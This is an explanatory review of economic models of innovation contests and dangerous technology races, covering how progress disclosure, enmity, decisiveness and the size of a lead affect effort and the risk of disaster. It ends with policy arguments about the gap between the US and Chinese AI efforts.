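With public progress, a designer on a fixed budget also has to choose between a final prize of 2 and one of 3.1. The smaller prize leaves more money for the Stage A award, so players try for longer and the project is more likely to succeed eventually. But with the smaller prize, the laggard quits as soon as the leader completes Stage A, and the leader needs another 24 months on average to finish, compared with 14 months when both stay in.

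### When to announce progress

Bimpikis and colleagues compared three main designs. With a live leaderboard, the designer announces progress at once. With a grand prize, the award goes to whoever completes both stages, and the designer announces no progress before then. In a contest with a silent period, the designer says nothing until a set date and then announces whether anyone has completed Stage A. If someone has, both players compete to the end, and if nobody has, both give up. If both players complete Stage A before that date, they share the award for it.

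The results below come from solving the equations for the example, with a starting belief of 50 percent and the same expected spending on prizes in each design. The last three columns are calculated assuming that Stage A is possible. The last column is the average discounted value of the innovation to the designer, as a share of what it would be worth immediately.

| Design | Award for Stage A | Final prize | Players give up on Stage A after | Chance of completion | Average time from first Stage A success to the finish | Value to the designer |
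|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live leaderboard | 1 | 3.1 | 10.2 weeks | 54% | 14 months | 0.48 |
| Silent period | 0.85 | 3.1 | 10.9 weeks | 57% | 14 months | 0.50 |
| Grand prize, no news | none | 3.9 | 12.5 weeks | 62% | 21 months | 0.52 |

The grand prize makes completion more likely because the players do not see each other fail. It also slows completion, because a player may give up on Stage A without knowing that its rival has completed it. Bimpikis and colleagues proved that both differences hold whenever Stage B takes longer than Stage A, the two designs cost the same on average, and the leaderboard's final prize is just large enough to keep the player who is behind competing.

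They also proved that, under the same conditions, a silent period always beats the leaderboard if it ends when players would quit anyway. The silence slows the loss of confidence, but any success still becomes public before the laggard gives up.

It is less clear whether a silent period also beats complete secrecy. The proof assumes that Stage B is extremely long and that initial belief in the project is low. Neither is true in the example, where the grand prize does best because the designer is patient enough to accept a slower finish. In simulations by Bimpikis and colleagues, the silent period beat both alternatives over a wide range of speeds for Stage B. The simulations used a discount rate of 1, at which a prize one year away is worth 37 percent of its face value.

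The encouragement effect is easiest to see in a fourth design, where the designer announces progress after a random delay. A player that has stopped working on Stage A returns to full effort when it hears that its rival has completed the stage. If Stage B is very long, a fixed date still works better, because with random delays each day without an announcement is slightly bad news.

A designer who cannot observe progress has to rely on the players to report it. A player who has completed Stage A would rather keep quiet, because a rival who hears nothing will soon give up. The award for Stage A can persuade the player to report it, and in the example any award above 0.32 is enough.

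Real contests have had features like these. Netflix ran a live leaderboard, but it also awarded progress prizes once a year, and most teams posted their improvements shortly before the deadline. Bimpikis and colleagues treat this as in effect a silent period, although they had to infer from online discussions how much teams were holding back. MathWorks, which makes Matlab, ran programming contests with an explicit silent period, called "Darkness", before participants could share their progress.

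*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compares open and closed phases of the same competitions and finds that the open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records over the same length of time. This is only weak evidence for the encouragement effect, because participants in the open phases could see the leading solutions and build on them. In the model of Bimpikis and colleagues, by contrast, a laggard learns that Stage A is possible but still has to complete it alone.

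### When nobody doubts the goal

Late in a race, players may no longer doubt that they can reach the goal. Bimpikis and colleagues model this by assuming that Stage A is definitely possible and that Stage B is quicker than Stage A. They also assume that the prize is too small to keep a player in the race once it knows it is behind.

When players can see each other's progress, both work at full effort until one completes Stage A, and the other then quits. When they can't, each becomes more worried over time that the other is ahead. After a while, a player still in Stage A cuts its effort to a fraction qμ/λ of full effort and holds it there, where q is the probability it assigns to its rival having completed Stage A and μ/λ is the speed of Stage B relative to Stage A. At that level, q stays constant because the rival's continuing work raises it as fast as the lack of a winner lowers it. If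 Stage B is twice as fast as Stage A and q is 30 percent, each player still in Stage A works at 60 percent of full effort.

Under some assumptions about the budget, the designer should do better by announcing the state of the race at regular intervals than by full disclosure or secrecy. If nobody has completed Stage A, the announcement removes the players' suspicion and they return to full effort. If both have completed it since the last announcement, they compete to the end. Bimpikis and colleagues explain why this should work better, but they do not state it as a formal result.

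To discourage its rival, a leader wants to hide its success when it is unclear whether the goal can be reached, and to announce it when the goal is known to be achievable.

Later work on contests where the goal is not in doubt has found mixed results on how much feedback matters. *Dynamic Development Contests* (Khorasani, Körpeoğlu and Krishnan, 2024) considers an organisation that cannot afford a prize large enough to get its project finished as fast as possible. Its best policy is to disclose each change in the race immediately with some probability that may rise over time but never falls. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) studies a two-stage contest in which both players pay their bids whether they win or lose. In equilibrium, expected total bids equal the value of the prize, so changing the feedback does not change expected total effort.

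### Encouragement without an announcement

In the contest that Halac and colleagues studied, a single breakthrough completes the project, so there is no partial progress. If the first player to succeed takes the whole prize and everyone hears about it, the contest ends and the success cannot encourage the others to keep working. But a success that players only suspect can still encourage them if the winners share the prize.

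They explain this with a two-period contest in which two players each choose whether to work. Suppose the innovation has a 50 percent chance of being possible, a player who works on a possible innovation succeeds half the time, and the prize is 100. The table shows the highest cost of working at which both players would try again in the second period after failing in the first. When successes are hidden, each player knows only of its own failure.

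| | First success takes the whole prize | Successful players share the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Successes public | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| Successes hidden | 6.25 | 10.42 |

When successes are public and both players have failed, their belief that the innovation is possible falls to 20 percent. Each then has a 10 percent chance of success, with an average reward of 75 because the other may succeed too, so working is worth 7.50. When successes are hidden, a player who has failed faces a one-in-six chance that the rival has already succeeded. If the first success takes the whole prize, effort is wasted in that case, and the value of working falls to 6.25. If successful players share the prize, a rival's success means the innovation is possible and half the prize is still available, which adds 4.17 to the 6.25.

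If the cost were 9, only the hidden contest with a shared prize would keep both players working. More generally, Halac and colleagues found that if successes must be either fully public or fully hidden, the best contest either makes them public and gives the whole prize to the first to succeed, or hides them and splits the prize equally. The hidden contest is better if the innovation is valuable enough.

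The reason for hiding progress therefore differs between the two models. In the contest of Halac and colleagues, the designer needs only one success and has no reason to keep a second player working after that. In the model of Bimpikis and colleagues, the designer wants both players to get through Stage A because two players finish Stage B sooner than one.

### When more effort is not the aim

The model of Bimpikis and colleagues leaves out the risk of disaster. The contest designer wants the innovation as soon as possible, and the laggard helps by speeding it up. A planner worried about safety might prefer the laggard to quit. In the example, the laggard quits once the leader's progress is public if the final prize is between 2 and 3.1. This adds ten months to the average wait between the first Stage A success and the finish, and those months would be available for safety work.

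However, such a planner cannot simply do the opposite of what the designer would do. Compared with secrecy, the live leaderboard in the example makes completion less likely but brings it sooner if it happens. The leaderboard would appeal to a planner who thinks the technology will be dangerous whenever it arrives, but one who thinks it will be safe if researchers have enough time might prefer secrecy, even though secrecy makes its arrival more likely.

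Either policy is also hard to apply to a race between companies or states, because nobody has the designer's powers. The prize depends on the market or the balance of power, and each developer decides what to reveal. The model also assumes two equally skilled players. If their skills differed, a rival's success would be evidence of its ability as well as of the project's feasibility, and would probably discourage the laggard more.

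Researchers who study races for dangerous technologies have drawn on both effects. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the 2019 paper by Bimpikis and colleagues for the point that a state that learns it is far behind may give up the prize, which lowers the risk. They also cite it for the point that even showing something is possible can increase competition, which gives states a reason for secrecy. In their own model, revealing capabilities also changes how much safety states give up. Stafford and colleagues cite the 2019 paper for the finding that large gaps can discourage laggards, but players in their model can also cut corners, which players in the 2019 paper cannot do.

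Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, have the opposite aim to the contest designer. In their model, a leader shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, which agrees in return not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Their precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. Paying the laggard to stay out would not work for long, because a leader far enough ahead would have no reason to keep paying. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard able to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to honour the deal. When the rewards of winning are high, such a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

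Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that can publish proof that its system has a dangerous capability. The warning prompts others to build defences, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made an advance. This news makes speeding up more valuable to the rival if the market is still open to competition, but discourages the rival if the laboratory's lead is insurmountable.

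A laboratory with more progress to protect loses more when its rival speeds up, so it issues warnings less often. A government might respond by rewarding warnings. In Ding's model, over a range of rewards, doubling the laboratory's total benefit from a warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival accelerate, so acceleration becomes four times as frequent. If the laboratory's only benefit is a lower risk of an accident that would harm it too, voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident, because the laboratory would warn only if the added protection outweighed the danger from a faster rival.

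Ding also gives a recent example. In 2026, OpenAI reported that it had started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This looks like the encouragement effect, since a rumour of a breakthrough is evidence that the problem is solvable. But OpenAI may also have hurried because it expected to lose the race for a solution, and we can't distinguish the two motives from this episode alone.

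Keeping progress secret might avoid such reactions, but it also makes it harder for developers to slow down together. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms see each other's new capabilities only after a deployment lag. A longer lag makes breaking a pacing arrangement more tempting, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

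## The view that a close race is the least safe

In the races described so far, a laggard can work harder, ease off or quit. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the option of taking fewer safety precautions. In its model, teams racing to build the first powerful AI can get ahead this way, and the temptation is greatest when rivals are nearly level, because a small sacrifice of safety is then enough to change who wins. The paper first appeared as a report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, then in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Many later models of AI races build on it.

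### Winning by giving up safety

As in the later model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each unit of safety lowers a team's performance by one unit. A team cannot change its capability x during the race. The team with the highest performance, x minus its safety level s, builds the AI, and the risk of disaster depends only on that team's safety level.

A team's payoff is 0 if there is a disaster, 1 if it wins safely, and 1 − η if a rival wins safely, where η is enmity. At η = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at η = 1 it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

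Because of the one-for-one trade-off, a leader with a gap of 0.1 can choose a safety level ten percentage points higher than its rival's and still tie with it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues generalised this model for two states. They kept the payoffs but let luck affect the outcome, using the logistic contest function with decisiveness m. If P is state i's chance of winning, its expected payoff is

uᵢ = P·sᵢ + (1 − P)(1 − η)sⱼ

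In the limit of very large m, this becomes the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which any lead in score decides the race.

### How far the laggard will go

In that limiting case, suppose both states know that the gap is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5. If both were perfectly safe, the leader would win and get a payoff of 1, and the laggard would get 0.5. But the laggard could lower its safety to just under 0.9, win, and expect a payoff of almost 0.9. The leader could then retake first place by lowering its own safety a little, and the laggard could respond the same way. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium through small steps like these.

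The steps stop when winning would be too dangerous for the laggard to want it. Let sₓ be the leader's safety and Δ the gap. To win, the laggard has to choose a safety level below sₓ − Δ, and that level is also roughly what it can expect from winning. By conceding, it gets (1 − η)sₓ. It therefore keeps undercutting the leader as long as

sₓ − Δ > (1 − η)sₓ

or, rearranged, as long as sₓ > Δ/η. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is therefore Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1:

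leader's safety = min(1, Δ/η)

laggard's safety = (1 − η) · min(1, Δ/η)

Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that equilibrium choices approach these values as m grows. With a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the laggard chooses 0.1. The leader wins, and the probability of disaster is 0.8. With a gap of 0.4, they choose 0.8 and 0.4, and the probability of disaster falls to 0.2.

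As long as the gap is smaller than η, the difference between the two safety levels is

Δ/η − (1 − η)Δ/η = Δ

so the leader spends its whole lead on safety and keeps nothing in reserve. Once the gap is larger than η, the leader can be perfectly safe and still have some of its lead left.

Both states lose from this competition. At a gap of 0.1, the leader's expected payoff is 0.2 and the laggard's is 0.1, whereas they would get 1 and 0.5 if both were perfectly safe. They cannot reach that outcome without an enforceable agreement, because the laggard would gain by breaking an unenforceable one.

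The greater the enmity between rivals, the larger the lead needed to make the race safe. At a gap of 0.1, there is no risk if enmity is 0.1 or less, but the probability of disaster is 50 percent at an enmity of 0.2 and 90 percent at an enmity of 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high either because the states are bitter rivals or because the technology would give the winner so much power that losing to almost anyone would be harmful. By contrast, few states would take large risks to be first with a slightly better fighter jet.

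### When luck also matters

Suppose the states are exactly level and one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning is worth ηs more to it than losing. The cost is an extra ε of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives the safety level at a tie:

s = 2/(mη), up to a maximum of 1

With enmity at 0.5, evenly matched states choose a safety level of 0.2 when m is 20 and 0.4 when m is 10. When m is 4 or less, they take no risk. States have little reason to cut corners when they cannot be confident that doing so will win the race.

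The same reasoning can be applied to states that are not level. The table shows the results for an enmity of 0.5.

| Gap | Leader's safety if any lead decides | Laggard's safety if any lead decides | Risk of disaster if any lead decides | Risk of disaster, m = 10 | Risk of disaster, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 80% | 58% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 20% | 29% | 4% |
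| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0% | 15% | 4% |

When any lead decides the race, the laggard is always less careful than the leader, but its carelessness does no direct harm because it never wins. At m = 10 and a gap of 0.4, the laggard wins one time in five, and its wins account for a third of the total risk. At m = 4, a tie is the safest position. The leader is perfectly safe at every gap in the table, but a laggard that is unlikely to win loses little by being careless, since its carelessness matters only if it wins. Even in this model, a close race is the least safe only if small leads strongly affect who wins.

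More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that when states know only their own capabilities, or not even those, risk rises with decisiveness whenever there is any risk. When capabilities are public, they proved only that risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one decided almost entirely by luck.

Closeness is also dangerous when players have only two options. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets each of two states either pause, with no risk of disaster, or race, with a 15 percent risk if it wins. It also allows a disaster to be worse than losing. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a disaster −1, and that m is 10. Level states both race, and the risk is 15 percent. At a gap of 0.3, the paper's formulas imply that the leader pauses and the laggard races. The pausing leader still wins 82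 percent of the time, so the overall risk falls to about 3 percent.

Adding competitors makes a race more dangerous partly because it narrows the gap between the two most capable teams. Suppose teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.44, enmity is 0.9, even the smallest lead wins the race, and everyone's capability is public. With two teams, the average gap is 0.48, and the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a 49 percent risk of disaster. With five teams, the average gap is 0.24 and the risk is 73 percent. This is one reason Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge.

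The loser of a race may also carry out dangerous tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by making overall safety a weighted average of both states' safety levels. Each state then suffers less from its own carelessness, because some of the added risk falls on outcomes in which the rival wins. In one case where neither state knows its own capability, weighting the two states equally lowers each state's chosen safety level from 0.8 to 0.44.

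### What the rivals know

If a close race is dangerous because each side knows it is close, secrecy might make it safer. Armstrong and colleagues compared situations in which teams know everyone's capabilities, only their own, or not even their own. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were nearly in the last situation, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work.

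To compare the three, suppose each of two teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill counts for more than cutting corners. The table gives the risk of disaster when enmity is 0.9 and any lead decides the race.

| μ | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 60% | 75% | 73% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
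| 2.88 | 0% | 15% | 28% |

In every row, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about their capabilities. At μ = 1.44, two such teams both choose a safety level of 0.8. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses x/1.9, so the weakest possible team chooses a safety level of 0. The risk it takes rarely matters to it because it rarely wins.

Even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.44, chooses a safety level of only 0.76. This is because weak teams give up more safety than strong ones, which narrows the range of scores to 0.68, compared with 1.44 for capabilities. When scores are closer together, a small cut in safety lets a team overtake more potential rivals, so strong teams have more reason to make one. Teams that know nothing about capabilities all choose the same safety level, so their scores remain as spread out as their capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues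 proved that ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge at every level of decisiveness.

Private and public knowledge are less simple to compare, because the danger arises in different cases. With private knowledge, the winner is careless only when both teams have low capability. If knowledge is public, the winner is careless whenever the teams' capabilities are close. Doubling the range of capabilities halves the chance that two teams are within a given distance of each other, but cuts the chance that both fall below a given level to a quarter. So public knowledge is more dangerous when skill matters a great deal.

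Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard, meaning that true information can do harm by becoming known. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the hazard depends on the race being decisive. In their simulations with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge until m reaches about 6, after which public knowledge is more dangerous. The difference does not keep growing, and in the limit the two are equally risky at these values, as the table shows.

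Decisiveness matters more when capabilities are public because the danger is concentrated near ties, where a small cut in safety has the most effect on who wins. Under the formula for a tie, evenly matched states at an enmity of 0.9 choose a safety level of 0.11 when m is 20, 0.37 when m is 6 and 0.74 when m is 3. When capabilities are private, most of the risk comes from weak states that hope to meet another weak state. A little more luck changes their chances, and so their choices, much less than it does for evenly matched states. Public knowledge also lets a state see when it is far behind, which gives it less reason to gamble than a state that only fears it might be.

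The resulting advice for governments changes over the course of a race. Early on, when decisiveness is low, publishing capabilities should reduce risk. Later, when small leads matter, doing so could start a dangerous sprint. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that hype can itself be harmful, because states respond to how decisive they believe the race to be.

Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the AI race, but there is some reason to think it has risen. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. If resources turn reliably into progress, luck plays a smaller part. However, high decisiveness also requires that a small lead wins the whole prize, and predictable progress does not by itself mean that it does.

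### The case for a large lead

If the leader's safety level is Δ/η, either reducing enmity or widening the gap raises it. Armstrong and colleagues proposed reducing enmity, for example by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Several people in the AI industry have argued for a wider gap between the United States and China, usually without referring to the model.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a close race is less safe than one with a large lead, in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to take over AI research and progress to speed up abruptly. Keeping such systems under control might require a six-month delay during this acceleration, or a large share of computing power for safety research. A country with a two-year lead could give up part of it to do this. A two-month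 lead would leave "no margin at all for safety", and he thinks the United States would almost certainly race ahead for fear of China.

Aschenbrenner does not expect a treaty to solve the problem while the race is tight. If a few months' advantage could be decisive, each side would be too tempted to break the agreement and too afraid that the other would. He would offer China a deal once it was clear the United States would win. China would receive a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

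Amodei made a similar argument in an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps use six months to make its own systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, it would have to worry both that China's systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate others. He also thought a lead would make regulation possible. He agreed with opponents of American AI safety laws who had argued that China would overtake a country that slowed itself down. In his 2026 essay he proposed keeping advanced chips from autocracies, so that democracies would have a buffer to "spend" on building AI more carefully.

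In May 2026 his company, Anthropic, published *2028* (2026), which calls for the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It predicts that in a neck-and-neck race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take less care, citing a count in which only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it also has a commercial interest in this policy.

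These proposals share the model's main prediction, that a leader will be more careful when its lead is larger, but they differ on how much of the lead it should use for safety. In the most decisive version of the race, the leader uses all of a small lead, while in Amodei's example it uses a quarter of its lead.

By a rough estimate from Gan's calibration, six more months of safety research would divide the danger at every later level of capability by about 1.7, though the developer would also run its existing risky systems for longer.

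### Would a leader use its lead this way?

In these models, the leader can use whatever lead it doesn't need for winning only on safety, because a narrow win is worth as much as an easy one. Real leaders may have other uses for it. Aschenbrenner himself argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as decisive a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. If so, each month of the lead spent on safety would reduce that advantage, and a government might prefer to keep it.

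A leader that pauses for six months also loses up to six months of its lead to a rival that keeps working. In the models where effort peaks at a tie, the smaller gap then makes both sides work harder. The model of Armstrong and colleagues leaves this out because each team chooses its safety level once and the race then ends.

The leader may also doubt that waiting would help. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the case in which disaster is equally likely whoever arrives first. Waiting is then useless as a precaution, and a developer would rather take the risk itself than leave the outcome to a rival.

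Another difficulty is that a company's room to slow down depends on its lead over its nearest rival. An American company may be a year ahead of every Chinese company but only a month ahead of its closest American competitor. It then can't use the year's lead to slow down unless that competitor slows down too. Amodei answers that the same law can bind all the companies in a country. Voluntary restraint by one company would slow the others much less. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals slow down too, but not all the way to that pace.

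Writers also disagree about how large a lead safety requires. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates ask for would set the United States back by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with a tenfold advantage in computing power. If that is right, the existing lead is many times larger than those measures require, and competition with China is a poor reason to reject them. The estimate does not include a six-month delay at a critical moment, which is why Aschenbrenner wants the lead.

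### The cost of getting ahead

A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei acknowledged in the ChinaTalk interview that the more a country relies on speeding up, the less time it has to be careful. Suppose a leader is 12 months ahead and five years from a dangerous system. If it cuts the five years to three while its rival's schedule stays the same, its lead grows to 36 months. But if it then spends only six months of that lead on safety, the system still arrives 18 months earlier than it would have at the original pace.

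The rival may also speed up in response, so an attempt to gain a safe lead could produce a faster race with the same gap. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if every party places enormous value on being first, the race will probably leave less time to solve how to control AI and draw resources away from safety research. The race would also make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research.

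Amodei prefers export controls on chips because they widen the gap without requiring the leader to speed up. Critics worry that a shortage of chips will push Chinese labs to find more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that finding such methods takes a lot of computing power, and that executives at Chinese labs describe the shortage as a serious constraint. This is evidence that the controls slow China down, but not that American companies would use the extra time for safety.

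The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues cannot show whether seeking a lead is worth the cost, because they fix each player's capability before the race begins. Players can move resources between speed and safety but cannot add to the total, so a close race is more dangerous but no more expensive. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that such races are usually too short for states to expand their military budgets greatly. They suggest that a model in which states also chose how much to spend might show that some would do best to stay out of the race.

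Companies do choose their research effort in Gan's model, and being level is safe if every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. All of them then work from the same frontier, so the gap stays at zero and none can get ahead by speeding up. Each also bears the full danger that its own research adds, because its findings make everyone's systems more capable. In Gan's baseline, three laboratories in this position would take 69 months to get through the period of greatest danger, compared with 18 months if they raced, and the probability of catastrophe would be 4 percent instead of 75 percent. Gan notes that real open-source releases don't fully meet this condition, because they are delayed, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

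## The view that a capable rival who has fallen behind is the greatest danger

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the race lasts one round, so nobody can wait for the technology to become safer. Stafford and colleagues let players wait, and find that a laggard can be the most reckless player in the race and becomes more careful if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, predict that rivals who discover they are close will cut safety drastically.

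Stafford and colleagues open with the example of the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but his colleagues kept worrying about a catastrophe until the first test in 1945. The United States continued the project partly because it feared that Germany was building a bomb too.

### Deploying now or waiting

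The model has three knowledge levels. At the end of each period, a player below the top level moves up one level with probability α. Both players then see their levels, and each decides whether to deploy or wait. Only a player at level 2 can choose between its most capable version and a weaker one that it understands better. A player at level 1 has only one version, which it barely understands.

A weaker version can be the same weapon used more cautiously. President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without asking him first. This made a fast response more certain, but he knew it also raised the risk of an accidental war.

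Deploying can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both players, or achieve nothing. The chance of a disaster is δ₀ if a player deploys the best version it can build, and a smaller δ₁ if it deploys a version one level lower. The chance that nothing happens is σ₁ for a level 1 version and σ₂ for a level 2 version. The table uses δ₀ = 0.11, δ₁ = 0.01 and σ₂ = 0.75 from one of the paper's examples, with σ₁ set at 0.86.

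| Attempt | Wins the race | Causes a disaster | Achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player at level 1, its only version | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| Player at level 2, weaker version | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| Player at level 2, most capable version | 14% | 11% | 75% |

If both players deploy in the same period, the more capable version goes first, and the other gets a turn only if the first achieves nothing. If the versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides which goes first. A player at level 3 can win without any risk.

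Winning is worth 0 to a player, losing −e and a disaster −1. Enmity, e, lies between 0 and 1, so both players would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

### When a laggard gambles

Suppose a laggard at level 1 is sure that the leader will win safely if it does nothing. Waiting is then worth −e. If the laggard deploys once, it causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and with probability σ₁ it is back where it started. It should try if

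−δ₀ − σ₁e > −e

which simplifies to

e(1 − σ₁) > δ₀

Stafford and colleagues call 1 − σ₁ low-tech performance, meaning the chance that a level 1 version ends the race, whether or not in disaster. Dividing both sides by it shows that the laggard gambles if enmity is greater than the share of its race-ending attempts that end in disaster. In the example that share is 11 out of 14, so the laggard gambles if enmity is above about 0.79.

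If the laggard catches up, it can deploy a version just as effective as its old one with a disaster risk of 1 percent instead of 11. It also has less reason to hurry. When two players at level 2 both wait, each is equally likely to reach level 3 first, so waiting costs each of them e/2, not e. Deploying the weaker version is better than waiting if

e(1 − σ₁) > 2δ₁

They could still choose the most capable version, but in the example it raises the risk of disaster by ten percentage points and the chance of winning by only one, which isn't worth it even with the advantage of going first.

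These two comparisons are the core of the paper's Proposition 2, which compares a race with a gap (one player at level 2, the other at level 1) with a tie at level 2. For some threshold τ above 2δ₁:

- if e(1 − σ₁) is greater than τ, the gap is riskier than the tie
- if it is between 2δ₁ and τ, the tie is riskier
- if it is 2δ₁ or less, there is no risk in either case, because both players wait for level 3

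Risk here means the probability that the race ever ends in disaster. Stafford and colleagues consider only Markov perfect equilibria in which both players follow the same rule and never randomise. Where the model has several such equilibria, they use the safest.

Solving the example with α at 0.01 gives the following.

| Enmity | e(1 − σ₁) | Laggard's choice | Risk of disaster with a gap | Risk of disaster at a tie |
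|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.014 | waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.021 | waits | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.60 | 0.084 | waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.126 | deploys | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.15, the leader also waits, and the danger comes only from the chance that the laggard catches up. At 0.60, the leader deploys its weaker version whether or not the laggard has caught up, so the gap makes almost no difference. At 0.90, the laggard starts gambling, and the race becomes six times as dangerous as a tie.

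Proposition 2 assumes that δ₁ is low and δ₀ is in a middle range. If δ₀ were very high, no laggard would gamble, and if it were very low, tied players would deploy their most capable versions too. The proposition also assumes that the rate of progress α is either low enough or high enough. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in the paper's numerical calculations the pattern holds for a wide range of other values.

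Enmity has to be very high in this example because the laggard's technology is so poor. If the technology ended the race half the time and the disaster risk stayed the same, the threshold under the simple rule would be only 0.22. Stafford and colleagues contrast Britain, which would hardly take risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, with Russia, which might.

### Laggards with no chance

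A laggard can also be too weak to be dangerous. If nearly all its race-ending attempts would end in disaster, it does better by waiting at any level of enmity below 1. Stafford and colleagues compare the players to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have a good chance of winning honestly and don't want to be caught cheating, while those far behind give up. The runners most likely to take a shortcut are those who are close enough to win if they cheat, but not otherwise.

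Danger can therefore rise and then fall as a weak rival catches up, because the rival's progress first makes a gamble worth trying and then removes the need for it. A policy of holding a rival back could keep it behind but still leave it in the most dangerous position. This complicates the case that Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic make for a large lead. A lead of a year or two might leave a rival with no hope of winning, or still able to deploy something powerful and desperate to do so.

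The leader may respond to a reckless laggard by becoming more reckless itself. If it expects the laggard to cause a disaster eventually, deploying its most capable version now may be the best way to end the race before that happens. Stafford and colleagues checked whether their results depend on this motive by assuming that a disaster harms only the player that causes it. One example of such self-inflicted harm is the American military's rapid switch from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when accidents in the United States killed more than 15,000 people. Under this assumption, the leader has no reason to pre-empt the laggard, but Proposition 2 still holds.

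In another extension, even level 3 is not fully safe. A large gap is then more dangerous than a small gap or a tie if enmity and low-tech performance are both high, but it is the safest of the three if either is low.

With three players, the race is safest with one leader and two laggards when enmity or low-tech performance is relatively low, and with a three-way tie when both are high. Between these cases, two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

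### Why the models disagree about close races

A laggard that stays behind causes no disasters in the most decisive version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, or in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. But in Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard can deploy in any period, and the leader's advantage does not make the laggard less likely to cause a disaster.

The disagreement is therefore partly about the technology. Stafford and colleagues assume that the risk depends on how well a player understands the system it deploys, not on how powerful the system is. Under this assumption, a laggard's best system is exactly as dangerous as the leader's, although it is less capable. This is plausible for a weapon that could start an accidental war, but less so for AI if the main danger is losing control of a system more capable than any before it, because the leader would already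 have surpassed the laggard's best system. The assumption would be reasonable again if a laggard could build a new and more dangerous kind of system by skipping safety work.

### Safety research can tempt players to deploy

The rule for when a laggard gambles implies that anything that lowers δ₀ makes a gamble more attractive, even though it also makes the most capable technology safer to use. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation and find that it can outweigh the direct benefit.

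In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the race starts with a gap. If the most capable version has a 22 percent chance of causing a disaster each time, both players wait, and if the laggard draws level, they deploy only the weaker version. The overall risk is about 4 percent. If researchers cut the 22 percent to 16, both players immediately deploy the best version they can build, and the overall risk rises to 17 percent. Even a cut to 6 percent would leave the race riskier than it was at 22 percent.

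Once players are deploying their most capable versions, any further improvement in safety reduces the risk. Players do this more often when enmity is high, so safety research is more likely to help between bitter rivals than between mild ones. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a partial advance in safety until it is large enough to outweigh the temptation to deploy more dangerous systems. They give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers had held back for fear of terrible mistakes. A modest improvement in reliability might persuade governments to field them while the risk was still substantial.

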